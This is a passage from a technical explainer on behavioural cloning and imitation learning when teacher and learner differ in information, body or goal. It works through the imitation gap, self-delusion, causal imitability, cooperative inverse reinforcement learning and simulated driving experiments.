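More recordings do not help, because the formula already describes a learner with an unlimited number of them. They only bring the clone's estimate closer to one in five. The loss at that picture cannot fall below −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8, or about 0.50. A driver who slowed down on a whim one time in five would produce the same loss, so a designer cannot use the loss alone to tell the two drivers apart.

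Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and this average the imitation gap. The randomness matters less than the actions the clone can never take. If the teacher never takes an action in any of the states that look alike to the learner, that action's average probability is zero, so the clone never takes it either.

### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call Poisoned Doors. In the version they tested, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a ten-digit code, in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The code is the same in every run, but the agent has to discover it. The other three open without a code. One gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the game picks the good door at random for each run.

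The teacher knows which door is good, opens it at once and earns 2. An agent without that knowledge earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 on average by opening a free door. Its best policy is to learn the code and open the first door every time, for a reward of 1.

The clone averages the teacher's choices. In the recordings, the teacher opens each free door in a third of the runs, and nothing the learner sees distinguishes those runs. The clone therefore opens a free door at random and earns −2/3. With N doors the same calculation gives

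$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1},$$

which approaches −2 as the number of doors grows.

The clone never tries the code because the teacher never did. An informed teacher has no reason to settle for a reward of 1, so the first door has probability zero in the average of the teacher's choices, and the recordings contain no digits of the code. Even entering a wrong code would be an improvement, since the reward for that is 0. Further training by reinforcement learning is unlikely to fix the clone, because it would first have to stop opening free doors and then find the one correct code out of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

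In the experiments, pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the predicted −2/3, when the designer could pick the best of ten random settings. Combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Both did worse than pure reinforcement learning, which used no teacher and scored 0.

### The imitation gap and the optimality gap

The clone in Poisoned Doors earns 2⅔ less than its teacher, but only part of this loss is due to cloning. The teacher earns 2, while the best policy available to an agent with the clone's observations earns 1. No training method can recover that difference of 1, because it comes from not knowing which door is good. The other 1⅔ is the difference between the best policy and the clone, which Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022) call the optimality gap in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*.

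The imitation gap compares two policies without involving reward, and it can be large even when the optimality gap is zero. Suppose a teacher knows which of two boxes contains a prize. Her clone opens either box at random and wins half the time. The clone copies her poorly, but no policy without her knowledge could win more often.

An optimality gap typically arises when the learner should gather information before acting. In one task from Nguyen and colleagues, a robot arm faces two blocks that look the same, one of them fixed to the table. The teacher knows which block is loose and picks it up. A robot that has only a camera picture should try to move both, but a fully informed teacher never demonstrates that. In the corridor, the robot could creep up to the corner and look around it. The driver doesn't need to look because she hears the footsteps, so the clone won't learn to look from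 her.

Once the learner has found the information it needs, its best policy is largely the same as that of a fully informed teacher. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expect such a teacher to be a useful guide for the part of a task after the search.

### A walk to a hidden goal

The weights in the average come from the training data, so the same teacher can produce very different clones. Weihs and colleagues give a second example, 1D-Lighthouse, that is simple enough to work through.

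A walker starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered from −N to N. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The walker can see i squares in each direction and remembers its own moves. A teacher who knows where the goal is walks straight there in N steps. Without that knowledge, the best plan is to pick a direction and keep to it until the end comes into view. If the goal isn't there, the walker turns round and walks to the other end. This takes N steps or 3N − 2i steps with equal probability, an average of 2N − i.

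Suppose first that the training states are a uniform sample of positions and past moves, regardless of where the goal is. The teacher labels each state with the direction of the goal. As long as neither end has been in view, the goal is on the left in half of the matching states and on the right in the rest, so the clone steps left or right at random. A random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to get within sight of an end, and from there the goal is another N steps away on average.

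| Walker | Average number of steps | N = 10, i = 1 | N = 50, i = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed teacher | N | 10 | 50 |
| Best policy without the information | 2N − i | 19 | 99 |
| Clone, goal-independent training states | (N − i)² + N | 91 | 2,451 |

Now suppose the training data consist only of the teacher's own runs, as in ordinary behavioural cloning. The clone's first step is still random, because half the runs begin in each direction. But every run that begins with a step to the right has its goal on the right and continues that way, so a clone that remembers stepping right also continues to the right.

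In half of its runs, this takes the clone straight to the goal. In the other half, it reaches an end with no goal, which the teacher never did, so the recordings don't show what to do there. The clone performs as well as the best uninformed policy if the network happens to turn the walker round, but half of the runs fail if it keeps walking into the wall. A clone without memory would wander at random in either case, because the views in the middle of the row are all alike.

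### Taking one's own action for a clue

The second clone treats its own random step as evidence of where the goal is. The step would be good evidence if the teacher had taken it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion and trace it to the difference between observing an action and choosing one.

In the smallest example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the teacher knows which is which. A model trained on her games correctly predicts that she will open each box with probability one half. Once she has opened box 1, it also correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because she only opens box 1 when the prize is there. If the model instead chooses the box itself by drawing from its own prediction, it may open box 1 by chance. It then predicts a prize with certainty by the same calculation, although the true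 probability is one half.

Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. For someone watching the teacher, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor is the evidence in the teacher's choice. A learner that chose the action without knowing θ has to leave this factor out:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

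In causal inference, do(a) marks an action that somebody set from outside, so the action is evidence about its effects but not about its usual causes. For example, a person who carries an umbrella because of a coin toss can't infer anything about the weather from carrying it.

The error can persist however much contrary experience the learner gets. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, one of which pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows the good lever and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the learner starts by giving each lever a 20% probability of being the good one, then pulls lever 3. These numbers determine the probability it should now give lever 3, and the probability it gives if it mistakes its own pull for the teacher's.

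| Result of pulling lever 3 | Own pull left out | Own pull counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 43% | 82% |
| No payoff | 8% | 33% |

A learner that counts its own pulls as evidence becomes more confident in lever 3 even when that lever fails to pay. In one simulated run, this learner pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five payoffs, although lever 1 was the good one. It settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs. The learner that did not count its own pulls was mostly pulling lever 1 by the end of all three.

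Swamy and colleagues ran a variant of this game for 2,000 rounds, in which the learner is told whether it pulled the right lever but the feedback is sometimes false. They varied the rate of false feedback and the teacher's error rate. The learner that counted its own pulls as evidence either matched the teacher or failed completely, and a slight change in either rate could switch the outcome. Where it failed, it tended to repeat its first random choice and was right in about a fifth of the runs. The learner that did not count its own pulls succeeded wherever the feedback carried any information. Both learners calculated their probabilities exactly, so the failure was not caused by a poorly trained network.

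Cloning worked over a wider range of false feedback when the teacher made more mistakes. This fits the formula. A careless teacher's choice is weaker evidence about which lever is good, so a learner that mistakes its own pull for the teacher's is misled less.

Ortega and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen in conversation. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer the menu is cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the menu is tacos, and the chatbot accepts the correction. But when the customer asks again, it answers cheeseburgers. Its first guess is still in the transcript, where it looks like a statement by someone who knew the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the observations clearly reveal the hidden fact, because the learner's own actions then add little to what it already knows.

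### Why recordings alone cannot correct the error

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, which trains the learner on runs containing its own actions, with the teacher's preferred actions as labels. The learner predicts the teacher's action, then draws and carries out its own, and the teacher reveals what she would have done. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger corrects for situations missing from the recordings, and with a matched teacher its advantage disappears once the learner predicts her perfectly. With hidden information, the bias remains for any size of network and any amount of data.

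Recordings can't simulate this, as the lighthouse walk shows. Suppose the goal in a recorded run is on the right, and the learner steps left. The recording cannot continue from there, because the teacher went right. Switching to a recording that begins with a step to the left doesn't help, because in all of those the goal is on the left. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a collection with every possible sequence of actions and observations would have this problem, because the hidden fact influenced which sequences occurred with which goals. They conclude that training from recordings alone needs additional assumptions about what is hidden, and leave open how to build those in.

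In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) finds a similar limit for a newer kind of robot policy, which predicts a future image or video and then infers an action that fits it. With unlimited recordings and exact training, such a policy converges to the same target as an ordinary clone, which is the teacher's action probabilities given what the learner can see. Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which every learner restricted to recordings falls short of the best policy in at least one environment. A learner that gets a single informative trial of an action can avoid any shortfall.

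### When the missing information does no harm

Policy averaging describes the clone's actions but not whether they lead to worse results. The driver's radio might affect when she changes lanes in the corridor without affecting any delivery. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test that distinguishes such cases from cases like the footsteps.

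The test uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it directly influences. Let X be the action and Y the outcome that matters, which the recordings need not contain. Zhang and colleagues call the teacher's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that gives Y the same distribution as under the teacher, in every world that fits the diagram. To check this, one deletes the arrows that leave X and looks for a set Z of quantities visible to the learner that makes X and Y independent given Z. In other words, once Z is known, the teacher's action must give no further information about the outcome apart from the action's own effects.

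If such a set Z exists, a clone that uses it as input matches the teacher's results. If none exists, no method can guarantee a match in every world that fits the diagram. Such a set always exists when the learner sees everything the teacher acted on. One also exists in the radio example, because the radio affects the delivery only through the driver. None exists in the footsteps example, because a person around the corner influences both the driver's speed and the chance of a collision.

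Zhang and colleagues give the example of a highway filmed by drones. The film shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver responds to. In a toy version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1 and her clone averages 0.5. The tail light in this version is equally likely to be on or off whatever the drone records, so any other policy based on the film would also average 0.5. The clone therefore has no optimality gap, even though the teacher's performance isn't imitable.

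A clone can also do worse because it has too many inputs. In a second highway example, the recordings include the braking of a car in the left lane. That car responds partly to the hidden tail light and partly to the weather, which also affects the outcome. A clone that sees the braking uses it as a clue to the tail light, so its driving varies with the weather, which the human driver's did not. In simulation, the clone without the extra input matched the driver's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018. With the extra input, the distance was 0.29.

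According to *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), if any set of inputs passes the test for a single action, so does the set of all quantities available to the learner that influence the action or the outcome, directly or through others. There is therefore no need to search through every combination. The braking in the left lane influences neither the action nor the outcome, so it is left out. For a sequence of decisions, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives each action its own set and applies the test recursively from the last action backwards.

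The learner may still succeed when a problem fails the test, for two reasons. First, the recorded data may show that imitation is possible when the diagram alone does not. Suppose the data include an intermediate result through which the action has all its effect on the outcome, such as each parcel's arrival time. If the learner can calculate from the data how its own actions would change the arrival times, it can look for a policy that reproduces the teacher's distribution of arrival times. That policy would match her results without copying her actions. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the teacher succeeds 82% of the time by responding to something hidden, and a learner that always takes the same action also succeeds 82% of the time.

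The second reason is that the test is for an exact match, and an approximate one may be good enough. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot in a maze, where wind disturbs its compass. The sequential test excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. If the robot's orientation is hidden, the condition for an exact match fails, but a clone that uses the remaining inputs can still approximate the teacher.

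These results depend on the diagram being correct. If the designer forgets that the driver can hear footsteps and draws no arrow for them, a clone that runs into people will pass the test.

### Learning the hidden fact during the run

Hidden information is less of an obstacle if the learner can gradually infer it during the run. A driver may know from the start that a robot's left wheel slips, and a robot with memory can detect this after a few metres. Swamy and colleagues study problems of this kind, in which a hidden context stays fixed throughout a run and the learner can use its whole history of observations and actions. They ask whether the learner's average reward per step approaches the teacher's as the run gets longer.

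The positive result needs two main conditions. The first is identifiability: the learner can work out what it needs to know about the context from a long enough history. The second is recoverability, a limit H on how much harm a single mistake can do, like u in the guarantee for DAgger. Early mistakes stop affecting the average in the long run, so an interactive learner's average shortfall per step is at most Hε, where ε is the error that remains late in the run, measured in the situations the learner itself reaches. If the policies available to the learner include one whose error approaches zero, interactive training can find a policy whose shortfall does too. A related guarantee covers learners that practise in the environment and match the teacher's overall behaviour without asking her anything.

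For ordinary cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of all the errors in the run, measured on the teacher's recordings. This sum can grow without limit even if the errors shrink to zero. Suppose a clone walks along a cliff and falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The risk per step approaches zero, but the chance that the clone is still on the path after t steps is only 1/(t + 1), and a clone that has fallen earns nothing more. Swamy and colleagues use this example to show that cloning can do as badly as their bound suggests. But the example contains no hidden context, so the proof shows that early mistakes can do lasting harm, not that hidden information causes them. The cliff also violates recoverability, so the guarantee for interactive learners doesn't apply there either.

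The evidence that hidden context itself hurts cloning comes from the lever game and from simulated running robots. In one test, a two-legged robot had to run at a target speed that changed from run to run. The teacher knew the target, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the clone a memory of the last five steps lowered its score, even though memory ought to help with this task. With DAgger, the same memory caused no sharp decline, and the learner eventually predicted the teacher's actions better than it did without memory. Swamy and colleagues trained each learner only four times, though the harm from memory also appeared with a second robot.

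The identifiability condition excludes the problems where the optimality gap is widest. It requires the history to reveal the context under every policy the learner might adopt, which rules out problems where the learner must act specifically to discover the context. Even for the lever game, Swamy and colleagues' proof assumes that some pulls randomly land on a lever other than the one chosen, which ensures that the learner keeps trying every lever.

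In the lighthouse walk, a learner trained on its own runs no longer treats its first step as evidence of where the goal is. But in situations that look the same to the learner, the teacher's labels are still half left and half right, so the learner moves at random until it sees an end. With 50 squares on each side and a view of one square, it takes 2,451 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 99 for the best uninformed policy. If every step spent at the goal earns a point, this delay has no effect on the average reward over an infinitely long run. But a delivery robot with a horizon of 1,200 decisions would usually run out of time before reaching the goal.

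## Teachers with a different body, a different goal or an intention to teach

A learner with better sensors or a longer memory can sometimes recover what its teacher knew. That doesn't help a robot with smaller wheels than the one the teacher drove, or a robot whose job is to serve the teacher. Even if the robot sees everything she sees and predicts her next action perfectly, that action can be wrong for it.

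### What counts as the same behaviour in another body

Suppose the office buys a second delivery robot with wheels a fifth smaller. If it replays the driver's recorded joystick settings, it covers 8 metres where the first robot covered 10, so it stops short of the door. It needs different settings to follow her route.

In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn call the search for a suitable match between two bodies the correspondence problem. They define a correspondence as a pairing of the teacher's states and action sequences with the learner's, such that corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. One action may correspond to several, and a correspondence may leave out some of the teacher's actions. In the animal studies they cite, when people raised their legs out of the water, dolphins copied them by raising their tails.

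Given a correspondence, the learner looks for actions that make the total dissimilarity small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i, t_i),\,(x_i, s_i)\big)$$

Here y and t are the teacher's states and actions, x and s are the learner's, and somebody has divided the behaviour into k stages. The measure d can count differences in actions, in the states reached, or in both. If k = 1 and d counts only differences in states, only the end result matters. When the teacher and learner have different bodies, the learner may need to behave differently depending on whether it is matching the teacher's actions, states or end result.

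Nehaniv and Dautenhahn mention simulations in which chess pieces imitate one another's moves. A small example of this kind shows the conflict. A queen moves from a1 two squares up to a3, then two squares right to c3. A bishop on a1, which can only move diagonally, has to imitate the queen.

| What the bishop matches | Its route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The final square | a1–c3 | One move, and it never visits a3 |
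| Both squares the queen stopped on | a1–b2–a3–b2–c3 | Four moves to the queen's two |
| Each move's length, and its direction as nearly as possible | a1–c3–e1 or a1–c3–e5 | Two moves, ending on the wrong square |

Which copy is best depends on why the queen was moved. If the purpose of going to a3 was to capture a pawn, the one-move copy doesn't achieve it, but if the purpose was only to reach c3, that copy is the best of the three. The record of the queen's moves doesn't include the reason for them. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn therefore treat the quality of a match as a judgement that depends on the observer.

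A designer who uses behavioural cloning has already decided which of the learner's actions correspond to the teacher's, because the loss compares each of the teacher's actions with the learner's action of the same name. More recordings help the learner follow this pairing more exactly, but they don't help a robot that needs a different pairing.

### Learning about the world from the teacher's movements

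A learner can also use a teacher without copying her actions. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, propose that a reinforcement learner treat the teacher's movements from state to state as evidence about how the world works. Their learner knows its own reward in each state but doesn't know where its actions lead. It sees which states the teacher passes through and doesn't need to know which actions she used.

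Suppose the delivery robot has never tried the swing door at the end of the corridor, and it watches another robot get through in nine attempts out of ten. If the two robots have the same abilities, the learner must have some action that works about nine times in ten, even if it hasn't found it yet. If the far side is worth 10 points to the learner and a failed attempt is worth nothing, then being at the door is worth at least about 9, which gives the learner a good reason to explore there.

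The 10 points come from the learner's own reward function, so the other robot may have had a different goal, such as collecting the post when the learner wants to get to the kitchen. Price and Boutilier contrast this with behavioural cloning, which they say assumes that teacher and learner "share the same reward function and action capabilities."

Watching a more capable teacher can mislead the learner. If the teacher is a robot that climbs stairs, a wheeled learner will overvalue the foot of the staircase and may keep going back to it. Price and Boutilier add two techniques to address this problem. In feasibility testing, the learner checks whether its own actions can produce the movement it saw, and if they can't, it stops relying on that movement. In k-step repair, the learner looks for a short sequence of its own actions that rejoins the teacher's route further on, such as taking a ramp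 beside the steps. Price and Boutilier report that both techniques were crucial in navigation tests where the teacher and learner had different abilities.

Implicit imitation lacks the main advantages of cloning because it needs a reward function and much practice. The formal model also assumes that the learner can fully observe the teacher's state, that the two have equivalent sets of states, and that neither interferes with the other. Two robots meeting in a narrow corridor would violate the last assumption.

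Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to use another agent's behaviour without any special procedure for watching it. They placed the learner in a two-room maze with a second agent. The reward was in one of eight corners, and only the second agent knew which. The second agent pursued its own task without trying to teach, and the learner received no extra reward for following it. A learner on its own could do no better than tour the corners. A learner that can see the other agent can still choose any policy that ignores it, so its best policy cannot be worse than that of a learner on its own.

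The second agent's knowledge was privileged information, as in the lighthouse walk, but here it helped, because the learner could watch that agent during the current run and infer where the goal was. A clone normally sees its teacher only in recordings of earlier runs, when the goal may have been somewhere else.

### Cloning a teacher whose actions nobody recorded

A learner can also use a teacher's movements without reinforcement learning. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) keeps the cloning step and fills in the missing actions with a model of the learner's own body. The procedure has four steps.

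1. Before seeing any demonstration, the robot moves at random and records each action along with its own state before and after.
2. A training program fits a model that gives the probability of each action for any pair of successive states. This is an inverse dynamics model, since it goes from effects back to causes.
3. For each pair of successive states in the teacher's demonstration, the model supplies the most probable action.
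4. The program trains a policy by ordinary behavioural cloning on the teacher's states and these inferred actions.

The model uses only the part of the state that describes the robot, such as its position, and not the part specific to the task, such as the location of the parcel, so one round of practice can serve many tasks. In several simulated domains, the method performed about as well as established imitation methods and learned faster once the demonstrations were available. An optional extension lets the robot practise with its new policy, then refit the model and the policy.

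Torabi and colleagues describe the third step as inferring the teacher's actions. Strictly, it infers the action that would make the *learner* move the same way, which is more useful for the small-wheeled robot. Suppose a joystick setting of 0.5 moves the original robot 10 centimetres per step and the new one 8. The new robot learns from its own practice that it moves 16 centimetres per unit of joystick, so its model labels a recorded movement of 10 centimetres with 0.625. A clone trained on these labels would follow the driver's route, so in the terms of the correspondence problem it would match her states but not her actions.

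The method still makes several assumptions. The learner has to describe the teacher's state in the same variables as its own, which makes it difficult to train robots on video of human hands, since the video doesn't show a gripper's joint angles. The learner must also be able to make each movement it sees. If the driver's robot moved 20 centimetres in one step, the new robot could manage only 16 at full throttle, but the model would still return an action because it has no way to indicate that a movement is impossible. The random practice has to include movements like those in the demonstration. For continuous actions, the model fits a bell curve, so if two very different commands have the same effect, it may average them, as the clone did when it drove into the box. Even if all these assumptions hold, the clone inherits the teacher's goal.

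Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, do not require the teacher and learner to share variables, and work from pictures of a teacher with a different body. They train a classifier to tell the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, and reward the learner for behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the teacher's. The classifier could succeed just by recognising whose body is in the picture, so they limit the information its internal representation carries about this to less than one bit, the amount needed to distinguish two equally common sources with certainty. They also collect pictures of both bodies when neither is attempting the task, and push this information towards zero for those pictures. The classifier then has only progress on the task to use. The method worked on balancing, manipulation and locomotion tasks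 with different bodies, but the learner again needs practice.

### When the learner's job is to help

All these methods deal with a difference in body, and implicit imitation also allows for a difference in goal, provided somebody has specified the learner's reward function. A household robot usually has no such function. Its designers want it to infer what a person wants from her actions and then help her get it.

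Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee. A robot can learn this by inverse reinforcement learning, but it shouldn't adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. A clone that makes itself a cup has copied the person's role instead of helping the person. They propose giving the robot the fixed objective of satisfying the person's preferences and letting it learn what those preferences are.

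They formulate this as the two-player game mentioned earlier, in which both players receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Each player has their own set of actions, so the robot doesn't have to do what the person does. Because the person benefits from what the robot does later, she has a reason to act informatively now.

In their worked example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and only she knows it. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. It can't copy her, because it has no action that makes two staples.

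The robot does best by acting on the average value of θ given what it has seen. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), and fifty of each are always worth 50, so the robot should make fifty of each if its average for θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the robot expects the person to do what is best for her on her own turn. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips 2θ, and one of each 1, so she would make one of each only if θ were 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

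Now let θ be 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is best for her when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If the robot realises that she is choosing this way, its best reply to each of her three actions stays the same, so neither has a reason to change.

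Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that acting well for oneself is not, in general, the best way to inform a learner, even one that expects the teacher to act that way. The benefit in this example is small because the person's choice changes in only 11% of cases. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

Their simulations show a larger change in behaviour. A program played the person and steered through a grid with rewarding areas, while a robot tried to infer from its path where the rewards were. When the program acted only for its own benefit, it went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When it took the robot's learning into account, it visited both of the good areas in the case they illustrate. A behavioural clone trained on those demonstrations would have copied the extra visit, even though its purpose was to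 teach. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better when the program took its learning into account.

### Should the robot assume that the person is teaching?

If people teach, a robot should gain by interpreting their behaviour as teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to compute solutions to these games and applied it to larger ones. In the solutions, the person taught, the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching, and she was better off as a result. But a solution specifies what both players do, and a designer can program only the robot.

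Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is teaching or that she is just pursuing her own goal, when it may be wrong about which. In their example, a robot may drive on the pavement and must infer from where a person walks whether it may also drive on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

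The robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees her on the pavement. If it assumes she is simply walking, it now gives a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it is certain that grass is forbidden. When she is simply walking and grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is teaching will become certain of a falsehood half the time. When she is teaching and the robot assumes she is simply walking, it reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence.

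Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking of these combinations. Let U be the payoff that person and robot share, H the person's behaviour and R the robot's, with subscripts for acting and teaching. Then

$$U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{teach}}) \ge U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{act}}) \ge U(H_{\text{act}}, R_{\text{act}}) \ge U(H_{\text{act}}, R_{\text{teach}}).$$

The first inequality holds because the robot that assumes teaching responds optimally to a person who teaches. The second holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well as simply acting when the robot assumes acting. The third holds because the robot that assumes acting responds optimally to a person who simply acts. A robot that mistakes teaching for acting therefore gets at least as high a payoff as one that mistakes acting for teaching.

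This doesn't settle which assumption to build into the robot. Payoffs of 10, 5, 5 and 4, in the order of the formula, satisfy the ranking, but with these payoffs a robot that met as many teachers as non-teachers would average 7 if it assumed teaching and 5 if it assumed acting. In the paperclip example the assumption makes no difference, because the robot's best reply to each action is the same under both.

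Milli and Dragan's evidence from people is therefore more useful for the choice. They used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group played only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would see their moves and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

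With both groups, the robot that assumed people were acting identified the reward function at least as accurately as the robot that assumed they were teaching. Its advantage was not statistically significant with people who were trying to teach. The robot that assumed teaching used a leading model from cognitive science, which researchers had fitted to this same experiment. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach, and found some support for this, but letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can make the robot worse at inferring what they want.

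The experiment used one simple task, and it does not show that cloning people who are teaching is safe. Both robots inferred a reward function, which a robot can use to plan its own route. Some of the people who were teaching walked over safe tiles several times to show that they were safe, and a clone would repeat those loops.

### Teaching a clone by choosing the situations

A teacher can also teach without changing her actions, by choosing which situations to demonstrate. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, work out the minimum number of demonstrations a clone needs when the teacher chooses them optimally.

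In their example game, a board has n slots in a row, each of which is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond. Each kind has a different number of edges, and diamonds with more edges are more expensive. The rule is to pick the most expensive diamond, or the rightmost one if several tie. With six slots there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 possible non-empty boards, and two demonstrations are enough to teach the rule for all of them.

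The learner scores each slot as w₁ × (slot number) + w₂ × (number of edges) and picks the slot with the highest score. It starts with every pair of weights as a candidate and discards those that are inconsistent with a demonstration.

One of the two boards has a single most expensive diamond, in slot 1, and a diamond with one edge fewer in slot 6. The teacher picks slot 1. For the learner to pick it too, the extra edge must outweigh the five-slot difference in position, so w₂ > 5w₁. The other board has two equally expensive diamonds, and the teacher picks the one on the right, so w₁ > 0.

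These two conditions determine the choice on every board. If the correct diamond has more edges than another, its advantage is at least w₂, and being further left can reduce that advantage by at most 5w₁. If two diamonds tie on edges, the one further right wins because w₁ is positive. A single board can't provide both conditions, since the correct answer would have to be slot 1 for one condition and a slot further right for the other.

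Recordings of ordinary play convey the same rule much less efficiently. Suppose somebody plays correctly on boards drawn at random, with diamonds of three to six edges. About half of the boards contain a tie for the most expensive diamond, so the learner soon finds out that w₁ is positive. But only 353 of the 15,624 boards, about one in 44, provide the condition w₂ > 5w₁. Roughly one in ten sets of 100 recorded games would contain none of these boards, and the learner could then still choose wrongly on them. If the player's boards never have the best diamond in slot 1, no number of recorded games will provide this condition.

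Few real teachers could match the two-board lesson. Bharti and colleagues assume that the teacher knows exactly which features the learner uses, and that some pair of weights reproduces the rule. Even then, finding the smallest set of demonstrations that together rule out every wrong candidate is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Always picking the most informative remaining demonstration keeps the number of demonstrations within a factor of log(A − 1) of the minimum, where A is the number of actions.

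On both boards, the teacher makes the pick she would make in an ordinary game, so the clone learns nothing it would have to unlearn. The person who makes one paperclip and one staple, or walks in loops over safe tiles, changes the action itself, and a clone copies the change. Teaching by choosing situations is therefore safer for cloning than teaching by exaggerating actions.

Choosing which situations to demonstrate can still do harm if the teacher has information the clone lacks. The clone averages the teacher's policy over that information, and the choice of situations changes the weights in the average. If the corridor driver records the corner only when she hears footsteps, because those runs are the instructive ones, the clone will slow down there every time.

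## Simulation experiments that vary the mismatch between teacher and learner

Nobody can list everything a human teacher notices, so it is hard to tell how much of a clone's failure comes from a mismatch. In a simulator, the teacher can be a program whose designer decides exactly what information it receives. The designer can remove one piece of information, record the program doing the task again, and train an identical network on the new recordings.

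Weihs and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse walk and separately varied how many squares the learner and the teacher could see. Each teacher followed the best policy for its own range of view. For each combination, they trained 25 clones and measured the average number of steps each clone took to reach the goal over 200 runs.

Clones whose teacher had the same range of view as they did came close to the best policy available to them. When the teacher could see even slightly further than the clones, they did much worse. A teacher with a short view takes longer to find the goal, but it demonstrates the searching that a short-sighted learner needs. The largest differences in view did not always produce the worst clones, which Weihs and colleagues attribute to the training situations changing as the learner improved.

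### A driving program that knows too much

City driving offers more ways for teacher and learner to differ. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied three of them in CARLA, a driving simulator. It started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that other researchers had written to produce demonstrations. PDM-Lite reads the simulator's map and computes a detailed route. It also reads the exact position, size and motion of every vehicle and pedestrian, predicts collisions from these and brakes to avoid them. The learner, a network called TransFuser v5, receives camera pictures and laser distance measurements and outputs a path and a speed.

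The driving score measures how well a car drives when its own decisions affect the situations it faces next. It is the fraction of the route completed, multiplied by a safety factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. If a car completes 80% of its route and commits two infractions that each multiply the factor by 0.7, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 on a scale of 100. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues tested on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres. They trained three networks for each result and averaged the scores.

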